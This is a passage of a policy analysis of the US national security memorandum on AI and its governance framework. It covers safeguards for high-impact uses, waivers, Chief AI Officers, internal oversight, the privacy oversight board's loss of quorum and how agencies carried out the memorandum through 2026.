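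### Decisions about the government's own staff

AI affecting federal personnel had a separate category with a lower threshold. The category covered AI that was "a significant basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or similarly serious effect on a service member, a federal civilian employee or someone with a job offer from the agency. The White House presumed that AI belonged in this category if it controlled or significantly influenced hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, dismissal, or findings about someone's job performance or physical or mental health.

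Agencies had to follow all the minimum practices for these uses and add four safeguards:

- They had to consult the workforce and its representatives about the AI, "as appropriate".
- They had to notify the people affected and obtain their consent, again "as appropriate".
- They had to tell a person when AI had informed an adverse decision about them, such as a medical diagnosis or a refusal of access to secrets, as far as law and policy allowed.
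- They had to give a person who disputed a decision a timely review by a human and a possible remedy, where this was practicable and lawful.

Suppose an insider-threat tool had flagged an analyst for downloading unusual files at night, and her agency had suspended her security clearance. The agency should have told her that AI played a part, and she might then have been able to explain that she was covering a colleague's shift. But the agency could have argued that its secrecy policies prevented it from telling her. The consent rule would have helped her less, because an employee who fears for her job may find it hard to refuse.

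The definition left out people who applied for a job and never received an offer. But the list of presumed uses included "making hiring decisions", so it was unclear whether the text covered an applicant whom an AI tool had screened out at the start. The definition also did not mention contractors' employees, although the general high-impact rules applied if a tool classified one of them as a threat.

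Civilian applicants now have a similar problem. OMB's M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but only where AI output is a principal basis for the decision. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). But if a recruiter reads only the 20 applications that a tool ranks highest out of 500, the tool has in effect rejected the other 480.

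### A tool that flags travellers

Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to begin following the minimum practices for both existing and new tools. The practices would apply, for example, to a classified AI tool that a border agency wanted to use to flag arriving travellers as possible terrorists. Such a tool would be high-impact because it would classify people as threats and could affect their entry to the country.

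All the figures are illustrative. Of 1,000,000 travellers, 100 are real threats. The tool detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless travellers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 flagged traveller in 102 is a threat, because terrorists are so rare. The tool classifies about 99 per cent of all travellers correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would be correct for about 99.99 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct, the tool would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent, a hundred times lower.

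**Benefits and risks.** The agency first had to write an assessment of the tool's purpose, expected benefits, potential risks and possible failures. It had to support the benefits with metrics or qualitative analysis, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks", the agency "should not" use the AI. "Unmitigated risks" most naturally means those that remain after the agency takes precautions.

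The answer depends on what happens to a flagged traveller. If officers question each one for five extra minutes, harmless travellers lose about 830 hours in total, and officers question 99 of the 100 threats. Officers choosing travellers at random would have to question about 10,000 to find one threat, so the tool makes their search roughly 98 times more efficient. If the agency instead refuses entry to everyone the tool flags, it turns away 101 harmless people for every real threat. An agency that assessed the tool honestly would probably approve the questioning and reject the automatic refusals. But the framework did not specify which metrics to use, so an agency could have written only "99 per cent accurate" on the form.

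**Data quality.** The agency had to consider whether its data suited the task, came from a reliable source and covered the range of cases the tool would be used on. For a commercial model, it had to document the data's general origin and quality to the extent practicable. A tool trained on old watchlists that included innocent people might repeat those mistakes, and this review could reveal them. Patel welcomed the data requirement as an addition to OMB's rules, but OMB's M-24-10 memo already had one. The framework did add a duty to document how the agency would measure the AI's errors and keep them within reasonable limits, and an agency that took this duty seriously would have had to count the 9,999 wrong flags.

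Tests had to take place "in a realistic context" and confirm that the tool worked as intended, brought the expected benefits and kept its risks under control. If they did not confirm this, the agency should not use the tool. A test that includes far more threats than the tool would meet in use can make its flags look more reliable than they are. Suppose a developer tests a threat-screening tool on 1,000 known threats and 1,000 harmless people. It flags 990 of the threats and 10 of the harmless people, so 99 per cent of its flags are correct. If about one in 10,000 airport passengers is a threat, the same error rates would produce about 100 wrong flags and, on average, one correct flag for every 10,000 passengers screened.

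The airport trial would give strong evidence of the problem. But it could not measure how well the tool detects terrorists from a single threat, so the agency would also need a test like the developer's. The framework encouraged pilots and limited releases as the last stage of testing.

**Independent evaluation.** Someone "not directly involved in the system's development" had to evaluate the tool for its planned use and make the results available to a board of senior agency officials. A competent statistician would notice the tool's wrong flags within minutes. But the evaluator could be the agency's Chief AI Officer, who was also responsible for promoting AI. The evaluation was also required only to the extent practicable, so an agency could skip it if it found one impracticable.

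**Bias checks.** The agency had to identify and reduce factors that might cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. Where applicable, this included checking whether the tool was much less accurate for some demographic groups. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. If a tool screened 100,000 travellers and wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent of a group of 10,000 and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, the overall rate would be only 1 per cent, but that group would receive 55 per cent of the wrong flags. Comparing error rates by nationality would reveal this if nationality defined the group, but comparing them by religion might be impossible because border officers may not know a traveller's religion.

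Under M-24-10, civilian agencies had to stop using AI for decisions, as far as the law allowed, if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. The framework had no such rule for bias, although its general test weighing benefits against risks could have led to the same result.

**Training and overreliance.** Agencies had to train operators on the tool's limits, risks and expected failures, assess those operators, and have a process to prevent overreliance. An officer who hears that the tool is "99 per cent accurate" may assume that a flagged traveller is almost certainly a terrorist. It is more useful to teach officers that 101 out of 102 flagged travellers are harmless. Yet an officer who has seen a hundred false alarms may stop taking flags seriously and let a real threat through. Agencies could formally meet the training rule with an online course and a short quiz,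 because the framework set no standard for the training or the assessment.

**Human oversight.** The agency had to ensure "appropriate" human consideration or oversight, make clear who was accountable for decisions, and have a way to escalate difficult cases. It could report human review of all 10,098 flags whether reviewers spent 30 minutes on each (about 5,000 hours in total) or 30 seconds (about 84 hours).

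Even careful officers might not solve the problem alone. If they cleared 90 per cent of the harmless travellers under suspicion and kept all 99 threats, about 1,000 harmless people would remain, ten for each threat. Officers also needed evidence that the tool had not used, since they would learn nothing new from looking at the same score again.

After launching a tool, the agency had to test it regularly, share the results with operators, and hold periodic human reviews "at appropriate intervals", whereas civilian agencies under M-24-10 had to hold reviews at least once a year. The agency also had to give staff protected ways to report unsafe or anomalous results. It needed a process for senior officials to approve uses that carried significant risks or could harm the country's reputation or foreign policy, for example by causing an ally's diplomats to be repeatedly detained.

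Monitoring works only if the agency finds out which flags were wrong. When officers turn away a flagged traveller at the airport, she is probably unaware of the flag, and nobody learns whether she was dangerous. If officials counted each refusal as a threat averted, the monitoring would show near-perfect success. They could avoid this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of flagged travellers, but the framework did not require it.

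### How waivers worked

A Chief AI Officer could waive "one or more" minimum practices for a specific AI application or component. The text set no maximum, so a waiver could apparently cover all of them. It was less clear whether a waiver could remove the four extra safeguards for federal personnel, which appeared under a separate heading.

Before granting a waiver, the officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials", which meant that the privacy officers could be left out. The officer also had to make a written determination, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would do one of these things:

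- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations";
- create "exceptionally grave damage to national security".

Only the Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver, because the framework prohibited delegation. Each waiver lasted up to one year, and the officer could renew it any number of times or revoke it at any point. The officer had to review all waivers annually, and reassess a waiver sooner if the conditions of use changed significantly.

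The officer had to tell the agency's leaders immediately when granting or revoking a waiver, and send the scope, justification and evidence to the department head and the National Security Adviser within three days. The waiver did not require their approval. Each year, the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads, as appropriate, had to publish the total number of waivers and the number still active.

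### Whether waivers swallowed the rule

The broadest ground was the "unacceptable impediment". The framework did not define "unacceptable" or "critical", and security agencies can describe much of their work as critical. Under the memorandum (White House, 2024), agencies were to balance safeguards against the need to use AI "to preserve and advance critical agency missions". To "advance" a mission could mean improving it, which is a much lower bar than preventing its failure.

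Civil society groups had asked for clear and narrow limits on waivers in a July 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center. M-24-10 had the same waiver wording, and Amos Toh, a Brennan Center lawyer, told Federal News Network that it was among the most robust frameworks for government AI but had "major loopholes". Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wrote in Just Security that the executive branch was "not tying its hands". She objected most to letting intelligence agencies oversee their own waivers, which she compared to grading their own homework.

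An emergency shows most clearly why agencies might need flexibility. Suppose kidnappers are holding hostages and speak a dialect that a new AI model can translate but no available linguist can. Testing the model fully would take six weeks, and hostages could die if the agency refused to use it. The agency could waive the full test, keep human oversight and tell commanders that the translation might be wrong. A waiver can also protect rights. Checking the traveller tool for religious bias might require the agency to collect the religion of a million people, and it could reasonably decide that the harm to privacy would outweigh the benefit of the check.

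The traveller tool is a worse candidate for a waiver. Suppose the agency wants to launch it before an international summit, and the airport trial would take three months. Border security is clearly a critical operation, so the Chief AI Officer has to judge only whether the delay is unacceptable. If the officer waives the trial, the agency loses the practice most likely to reveal mistaken flags. The written risk assessment is meant to guard against this, but without realistic results it would have to rely on the developer's overly favourable test.

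The framework did not require an agency that waived a practice to take another precaution in its place. Such a requirement would have helped in this case, for example by limiting the use of flags to selecting travellers for questions until the trial was over. Waivers also did not become harder to renew over time. A three-month delay for testing might be unacceptable before a summit, but an agency has time to run the test if it keeps renewing the waiver for three years.

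Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, proposed a stricter approach in which the National Security Council would lead several agencies in reviewing high-impact operations, with a high bar for waiving the review. This would suit self-spreading cyber weapons, because decisions about them are rare and a mistake could affect other countries. It would be slow for the many less dramatic uses on the list, and officials with dozens of cases to read might approve them without much thought.

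Trump's officials had the opposite complaint. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The broad waiver weakens this complaint, since an agency could remove a safeguard that seriously obstructed its work. But one senior official had to justify each waiver in writing, so a department with hundreds of high-impact tools could still have found the process slow. The rules could therefore have burdened careful agencies even if a determined one could easily have avoided them.

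The wording was therefore loose enough to let an agency waive almost any single safeguard, but the procedure discouraged routine waivers. An agency could avoid the safeguards more easily by deciding that a tool was not high-impact. A waiver sent the officer's reasons to the National Security Adviser within three days, whereas a finding that AI output was not "a principal basis" for a decision required no such notice. An agency could have argued this for the traveller tool on the grounds that officers, not the AI, decided whom to admit. The presumption for terrorist classification was meant to prevent that argument, because a tool that selects whom officers question has a significant influence on the outcome.

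OMB kept "unacceptable impediment" as a ground for waivers in M-25-21, so it still applies to civilian agencies as of December 2026. Those agencies publish waiver summaries, which outsiders can use to judge how strictly officials interpret the phrase. The two yearly totals that the framework required would not have shown whether an agency had waived training for a translation program or testing for a tool that labels people as terrorists.

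## Oversight inside agencies, public reporting and the civil liberties objections

Waiver notices were part of a larger reporting system that ran mostly inside the executive branch, and the framework did not create an outside reviewer. It gave each covered agency a Chief AI Officer, a governance board, and officials responsible for privacy and civil liberties. They had to monitor how the agency used AI and report problems upwards.

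These arrangements lapsed on 5 June 2026. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that NSPM-11 promises to give soldiers and intelligence staff the best AI "while ensuring their responsible use". Several older checks rest on statutes, so Trump's order did not remove them. They include privacy officers in the main security departments, inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress.

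### How a report of misuse would travel

Suppose an analyst notices that the threat-scoring tool that flagged the protester outside a military base keeps flagging people whose files contain little except attendance at protests. Flagging them might violate the ban on tracking people for exercising their rights.

Under the White House framework, her report would probably go to the privacy and civil liberties officer. The officer would assess it and, if they found misuse, tell the agency's leaders, the Chief AI Officer and, where applicable, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence. The National Security Adviser would hear of it "as appropriate".

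| Who | Role in the case | Power to stop the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Reports what she saw | None under the framework |
| Privacy and civil liberties officer | Assesses the report, records it and passes it on | Could only advise |
| Chief AI Officer | Checks whether the use complies with the rules | Probably, though the framework did not say so directly |
| Governance board | Reviews whether the tool performs as intended | Governed the agency's AI, but had no stated veto |
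| Agency head | Decides what to do | Yes |
| National Security Adviser | May receive the report | No command over departments, but could take the matter to the President |

The Chief AI Officer's position is the least clear. The officer had to work with other officials to set up controls so that the agency used only AI that complied with the rules. That suggests a power to halt the tool, but an agency head who disagreed could presumably overrule the officer. If the tool was running under a waiver, the officer could revoke the waiver at once. But a waiver could not excuse a banned use, so the dispute here would be over whether the protests were the only reason for the flags.

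The privacy officer's one real advantage was a direct reporting line. Officials who oversaw AI were to report to the agency head or the principal deputy, so the analyst's complaint could reach one of them without the Chief AI Officer's approval.

But the framework set no deadline for any of these steps, so a report that an agency was tracking protesters could wait for months. By contrast, a Chief AI Officer had three days to report a waiver to the National Security Adviser. The framework also said that agencies "should" consider giving their oversight officials tasks such as handling misuse. However, a separate rule required every agency to have procedures for investigating and correcting incidents, so an agency could not simply ignore the report.

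### Protection for the analyst

Agencies had to update their whistleblower protections "as appropriate", so that staff could report AI that improperly harmed civil liberties, privacy or safety. The rule covered everyone who used AI in a national security system "or otherwise for military and intelligence purposes", which was wider than the framework's general scope. But it mentioned only people who use AI, not those who build it. An engineer who built a scoring tool and knew that it gave too much weight to protests might have had to rely on other protections.

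Protected complaints went to the agency's own oversight officials. Agencies were also to consider procedures for anonymous complaints, and for keeping complaints confidential so that staff could speak without fear of reprisal. Confidentiality did not extend to "significant misconduct", including violations of law. This exception was sensibly meant to stop officials from withholding evidence of a crime, but an analyst could also read it as a warning that her name might be disclosed if her complaint was serious enough.

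The analyst also had ways to report outside the framework. A 1998 statute, still in force, lets intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and, through that office, to the congressional intelligence committees. In Just Security, Ashley Deeks and Brianna Rosen, both former White House officials, welcomed the attention to whistleblowers, but Rosen added that it was "hardly a substitute for proper oversight". Whistleblowers can report only the problems they see, and the analyst would have had nothing to report if the tool had shown her only a score and not the protests behind it.

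### The Chief AI Officer's two jobs

Covered agencies had until 23 December 2024 to appoint a Chief AI Officer and set up an AI governance board, unless they already had them. The framework gave the officer about eighteen duties. These included promoting AI by removing barriers to it, recommending investments and advocating for it within the agency and to the public, as well as overseeing compliance, assessing risks and keeping the inventory of high-impact uses. The same officer also granted waivers and could serve as the independent evaluator of a tool.

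There is a reasonable case for combining the jobs. A compliance office that knows little about AI may approve bad tools or block good ones, and engineers may stop consulting it. An official who controls the technical staff and can influence the agency head can get a faulty tool repaired early, when it is easier to fix. Sullivan's argument that clear safeguards speed up adoption also implies that one person can sensibly pursue both safeguards and adoption.

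A Chief AI Officer's duties to promote AI and manage its risks can conflict. If the agency head measures success by the number of people using AI, an officer who suspends a popular tool damages her own record. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double duty, promoting nuclear power while regulating its safety, until Congress split it up in 1974. Unlike the commission, which regulated private companies, a Chief AI Officer manages risks that her own agency creates. Most large organisations expect managers to do that, but they usually also have auditors who don't answer to the manager.

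The governance board was a partial safeguard. It had to include senior officials for privacy and civil liberties, law, cybersecurity, data, budget, purchasing and information technology, and someone from the part of the agency that would use the AI. A privacy officer could therefore object in front of colleagues. But the Chief AI Officer chaired the board or chose its chair, and the framework did not require votes, minutes or a fixed meeting schedule.

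### What agencies recorded and what the public saw

The framework produced a lot of paper, most of which had no guaranteed reader outside the executive branch.

| Record | Who received it | What the public could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inventory of high-impact uses, with each use's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards | National Security Adviser | Nothing |
| Reasons for each waiver | Agency leaders and the National Security Adviser; also the privacy officers' annual reports | Yearly totals, and any details that secrecy rules allowed |
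| Misuse reports and lessons learned | Agency leaders, with some going higher | Nothing |
| Yearly report on AI oversight | Agency head, at a minimum | As much as secrecy rules and other law allowed |
| Banned and high-impact categories that a department added | National Security Adviser | An unclassified list |

The yearly oversight report could have been the most informative of these. It had to be unclassified as far as practicable, with any classified material in an annex. But EPIC complained that the framework gave few details about what a public report should contain. An agency could therefore have described its training courses and committee meetings without mentioning the protesters.

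Critics paid too little attention to the framework's reporting requirement for waivers. Privacy officers had to include the scope, reasons and evidence for every waiver in their reports under a 2007 law, and those reports go to committees of Congress. This gave Congress an indirect way to learn about waivers, although Deeks was right that the memorandum itself did not require agencies to tell Congress anything. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center called the waiver provision potentially important but was doubtful, because earlier reports of this kind had often been "sanitized" and short on detail, possibly after agency leaders had checked them.

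Civilian agencies' public inventories contain much more, together listing over 1,700 AI uses for 2024. A journalist can look up a tool, ask the agency how it tested it, and check the next year whether the agency has dropped it, but nobody outside government could do this with a security agency's high-impact inventory.

Public disclosures also have gaps, so a rule requiring them helps only if someone checks that they are complete. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the FBI uses AI to process and score tips from the public, yet its published privacy assessment of the system does not mention AI. Agencies also often issue such assessments years after a system is first in use.

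### The case against self-policing

The most common complaint was that agencies would oversee themselves. The ACLU used the phrase "police themselves" on the day of the release (Newsday, 2024). The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, made the same criticism, according to *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (Miller, 2024).

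Patel wrote that the Department of Homeland Security's privacy and civil rights offices had "consistently failed" to prevent religious profiling, political surveillance and intelligence reports on journalists. She blamed the offices' weak legal powers and a lack of support from the department's leaders. The framework asked agency heads to give oversight officials enough information, expertise and money, but an agency head who did not want scrutiny could decide how much was enough. In March 2025 the Trump administration moved to dismiss nearly all of the staff of the department's civil rights office.

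Officials told reporters that the rules would ensure responsible use and help the United States keep up with China. Those are reasons for an agency to want rules, but they don't explain why it should enforce them against itself. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, gave a better reply. He was sceptical that security agencies would use AI responsibly, but pointed out that the documents protected people more forcefully than the law strictly required. Insiders also have the advantage of holding clearances, knowing the missions and being able to inspect a tool while it is running. These are good reasons to have internal oversight, but there still needs to be someone who can disagree with the agency head without losing their job.

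### Secrecy and hidden errors

Patel warned that the work the documents required would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Outsiders could not tell which programmes fell under the framework and which under OMB's rules. Deeks calls the problem a "double black box" because AI systems are often hard to explain and agencies use them in secret operations. A mistake inside the model can go unnoticed because few people understand it and those who might are not allowed to examine it.

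The framework called transparency "essential to earning and retaining public trust", but it protected classified information in nearly every clause on publication, with good reason. If the public knew exactly how the threat-scoring tool worked, a real attacker could learn to stay below its threshold. Critics largely accept this, and *Bringing Transparency* concedes that some aspects of these systems may need to stay secret.

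The disagreement is over how much agencies can safely disclose, and experience with surveillance suggests they can disclose quite a lot. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, and some Americans' messages end up in the same databases. The programme is highly classified, but the intelligence agencies publish yearly figures on it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the FBI searched for Americans' information 7,413 times in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the more than 57,000 searches in 2023. These figures identify no suspect or method, but they show whether the bureau is changing its behaviour. An agency could have published similar totals for the scoring tool, such as how many people it flagged and how many flags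 analysts later rejected.

### Notice, remedies and the courts

Patrick Toomey of the ACLU called the lack of notice and redress "a huge hole". Without notice, people cannot correct an agency's mistakes, and they struggle in court. Before the memorandum came out, Patel and Toomey argued that notice helps people obtain the information they need to challenge a biased or inaccurate decision.

One objection to requiring notice is that it can warn a dangerous person. Toomey accepted that the content and timing of a notice might depend on the circumstances, but not that the duty to give one should disappear. Agencies could notify people after an investigation closes, or tell them that a decision had involved AI without revealing the data. The framework also suggested complaint procedures, and Homeland Security has an older redress programme for travellers who are repeatedly stopped, which does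 not require them to prove why they were stopped. Such programmes do little for people whose only injury is that analysts are reading their messages.

Nobody could sue to enforce the framework, so anyone it failed to protect had to rely on the Constitution or a statute. Secrecy makes such claims hard to bring. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to. A protester on the analyst's list would face the same difficulty, because she would have to show that the tool affected her and only the agency would know whether it did.

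If people could sue over every missed safeguard, suspects could use lawsuits to find out what the government knows about them. Judges can limit that risk, as they do when classified evidence comes up in criminal trials. The case for allowing lawsuits is stronger for serious harm, such as detention or the loss of a job, than for paperwork filed late.

### The risk of cancellation

Patel also raised the possibility that a new administration might not keep the documents. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute noted that Republicans had already called for repealing Biden's order on AI, though he thought the parties agreed on the need to use AI for security and on its potential for misuse. Venkatasubramanian saw an advantage in having a separate framework, because officials could revise it quickly.

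Trump's withdrawal of the safeguards showed that Patel was right to worry. Flexible rules may well be better for technical details, such as how to test a new kind of model. The case for letting each president decide whether the protesters have any protection at all is less obvious.

### The oversight board loses its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was the closest thing to an outside reviewer. Congress gave the five-seat board access to classified information so that it could review counterterrorism programmes. Neither the memorandum nor the framework mentioned the board, as Toomey complained, but it was already looking at AI.

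For a public forum in July 2024, the board collected comments from several of the groups that later criticised the memorandum. EPIC (2024) told the board that agencies should never use some technologies, including face recognition, for surveillance. Bogen, speaking for CDT, warned that AI could greatly expand indiscriminate surveillance if agencies used it to sift huge collections of text, audio and video.

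On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, a White House official told the board's Democratic members to resign within two days or lose their posts. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and Trump fired them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. He also fired a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join their lawsuit, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). That left the Republican Beth Williams as the only member of a board that needs three for a quorum.

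LeBlanc and Felten won at first, when Judge Reggie Walton ruled on 21 May 2025 that Trump had fired them unlawfully and ordered their reinstatement. He reasoned that if a president could fire members at will, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The White House replied that the Constitution lets the President remove people who exercise his executive authority.

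On 1 July, the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order, finding that the government had met the "stringent requirements" for doing so. The court thought the government would probably win the appeal because Congress had not clearly limited the President's power to remove board members. Twenty states and Arizona's legislature backed the government, while eleven members of Congress opposed it (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence*, 2025).

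The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about another agency. The justices held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. That ruling makes LeBlanc and Felten much less likely to win. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, the Brennan Center's James (2026) was still urging the appeals court in November to side with them.

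A win might change little in practice. Felten's term had already expired, and he could have stayed only until 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, but he and Williams would still be one member short of a quorum.

The board's staff can continue existing projects under a policy the board adopted in October 2024, while it still had a quorum. Williams said that staff could publish reports as long as one member remained. However, a staff report is not a board decision. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* gives the example of face recognition at airports, which the board had studied for several years but could not issue a report on without a quorum.

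An April 2026 staff report on section 702 found the programme valuable, said that recent reforms had improved compliance, and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans' information too rarely. Jake Laperruque of CDT called it "a BethCLOB report", a pun on Beth Williams's name and the board's initials, PCLOB. The board's spokesperson answered that professional staff had written it under rules the full board had adopted. The staff may have been right about the FBI, but because Williams was the only member, readers could not see which findings a Democrat or a civil liberties specialist would have disputed.

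### Records lawsuits, inspectors general and Congress

Outsiders can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. The ACLU sued the National Security Agency in April 2024 for records on its use of AI. In such a suit, a court can order the agency to search its files and justify what it withholds, but the Act exempts properly classified information, and another statute lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. So a plaintiff is more likely to get general policies than the error rate of a particular tool.

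EPIC had more success against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it also had to open its meetings to the public. The rulings were a useful precedent for commissions, but this one did not run surveillance programmes.

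Inspectors general can examine classified programmes, demand documents, interview staff and report to Congress, but they cannot order an agency to stop using a tool. They also have larger budgets than the oversight board. Patel and Toomey put the board's 2023 budget at $12.3 million, against $149 million for the Justice Department's inspector general and $214.9 million for Homeland Security's. But AI is only a small part of what those offices examine.

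The independence of inspectors general has weakened too. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them on 24 January 2025, including the Pentagon's. In September 2025, a judge ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The offices still exist, but an inspector general considering an unwelcome investigation now knows that a president could dismiss them and that a court might not reinstate them.

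Congress gets more information than the public. The law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, with or without the memorandum. But this duty is general, so an agency could brief the committees on a surveillance programme without explaining how an AI tool chose the targets. Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, backed the memorandum but wanted the administration to work with Congress on a clearer strategy, according to Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024).

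Outside reviewers with access to classified information have found problems before. Nextgov credits the oversight board with a major role in exposing violations of section 702, because its members could see classified data. The FBI has acknowledged improper searches for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. Those searches resemble what the invented analyst saw, and they happened in a programme that already had internal compliance rules.

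### Remedies compared

The easiest proposal to adopt was more publication. *Bringing Transparency* called for agencies to review their AI inventories, impact assessments and legal opinions for release, publish summaries where redactions would make a document unreadable, and issue yearly reports with error rates. It compared these steps to the declassification of significant opinions from the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Officials black out some operational details in those opinions, but the public can still read the legal reasoning and learn about violations. More publication would help journalists and Congress, and a president could order it without a new law, but it would depend on agencies to describe their own failures honestly.

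An independent reviewer could check those descriptions. Patel and Toomey proposed in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* that Congress either expand the oversight board or create a new authority for all AI in national security systems. The existing board was too small for the job. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist, and every member except the chair worked part-time. Its mandate covered counterterrorism, so it might have had no authority over a tool used to catch foreign spies.

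The new authority would have full-time members, technical experts, and access to training data and models. Each agency would have to tell it about existing and planned AI systems. It could therefore have examined the scoring tool before the analyst complained, and perhaps found during testing that the tool gave too much weight to protests. Like the board, it could only recommend that an agency stop using a system. That limits the harm if the authority misjudges a military need, but an agency head could still refuse to stop.

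*Slaughter* has made this proposal harder to carry out. Congress can create a board with members from both parties, but a president can now fire the members he dislikes. A reviewer inside Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, would be safer from dismissal. Intelligence agencies have long resisted giving that office full access, so Congress would have to spell out the office's right to see classified AI systems.

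Deeks preferred a statute on high-risk national security AI, with a review by several agencies as the fallback. A statute would have survived the change of president in 2025 and could have given people a right to notice or a remedy. It would also be slower to amend, so Congress would do better to set the basic duties in law and leave the testing methods to officials. Even under a good statute, someone would have to discover violations. If Congress required the agency to test the scoring tool but gave no outsider access to the results, the protesters would still depend on the analyst to report problems.

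## How agencies carried out the memorandum, October 2024 to June 2026

NSM-25 was in force for 589 days, and Biden was president for only the first 88. Most of the deadlines fell after he left office, so agencies had to do much of the work under Trump, who had ordered a review of the memorandum on his first day back in office. The best-documented response came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which ordered intelligence agencies to adopt the framework's bans and safeguards three days before Trump's inauguration. The Pentagon's 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity, by contrast, does not list the memorandum among its references. Other departments are harder to judge from outside because most of the required paperwork was meant for the White House, not the public.

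### The deadlines

The table lists the main governance tasks, with deadlines counted from 24 October 2024. Many of them required a report or a meeting that agencies had no duty to make public, so the lack of a public record doesn't show that officials missed the deadline.

| Due | Task | Responsible body | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 (day 30) | Set up a working group on buying AI | Pentagon and ODNI | No duty to publish |
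| 8 December 2024 (day 45) | Form the coordination group of Chief AI Officers | Eleven agencies | No duty to publish |
| 23 December 2024 (day 60) | Appoint Chief AI Officers and set up governance boards | Covered agencies | Partial: in January 2025 ODNI gave intelligence agencies 30 days to name their officers |
| 20 January 2025 (day 88) | *Trump takes office* | | |
| 23 March 2025 (day 150) | Issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems | NSA director | No duty to publish; not in the Pentagon's July 2025 reference list |
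| 22 April 2025 (day 180) | Issue or update guidance on AI governance | Eight named departments and offices, and other covered agencies | ODNI and Homeland Security issued directives in January 2025 |
| 22 April 2025 (day 180) | Begin following the safeguards for high-impact uses | Covered agencies | ODNI ordered intelligence agencies to adopt them; no duty to publish inventories |
| 22 May 2025 (day 210) | Recommend changes to purchasing rules | The working group | No duty to publish |
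| 21 July 2025 (day 270) | Report progress to the President | State, the Pentagon, Commerce, Energy, ODNI, the UN mission and the Agency for International Development | No duty to publish |
| 24 October 2025 (day 365) | Report on shared AI systems | The coordination group | No duty to publish |

The evidence is partial and hard to interpret, as the deadline for Chief AI Officers shows. ODNI gave intelligence agencies until 16 February 2025 to name their officers, a 30-day period that ended eight weeks after the framework's deadline. Some agencies may have been late, or ODNI may only have wanted written confirmation of officers already in place.

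Only one round of the yearly progress reports came due before Trump rescinded the memorandum. The second would have been due about six weeks later, on 21 July 2026.

Biden's officials finished some work ahead of schedule. The Council of Economic Advisers published its study of AI talent in January 2025, three months early, and ODNI issued its directive 95 days before the deadline for agency guidance. Officials about to leave government had reason to hurry, since their successors might not want to finish the work.

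### What Trump's first orders changed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That order revoked 78 of Biden's actions but did not mention NSM-25. It could have included NSM-25, since it revoked presidential memoranda, on subjects such as offshore drilling, as well as executive orders.

Trump instead told his National Security Adviser to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term for harm to "national security, domestic resilience, and American values" and to recommend by 6 March which ones to rescind. The order did not suspend any of them in the meantime.

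A second review began three days later. In *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump made it US policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". He told three of his advisers to examine everything the government had done "pursuant to" Executive Order 14110 and identify anything that might obstruct that policy. This almost certainly included the memorandum, which states in its first sentence that it fulfils section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110.

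But the order let agency heads suspend or rescind only "agency actions". A president's memorandum is not an agency action, so a cabinet secretary could not have suspended it. A secretary might have been able to suspend guidance their own department had written under the memorandum, because a later presidential order prevails over an earlier one.

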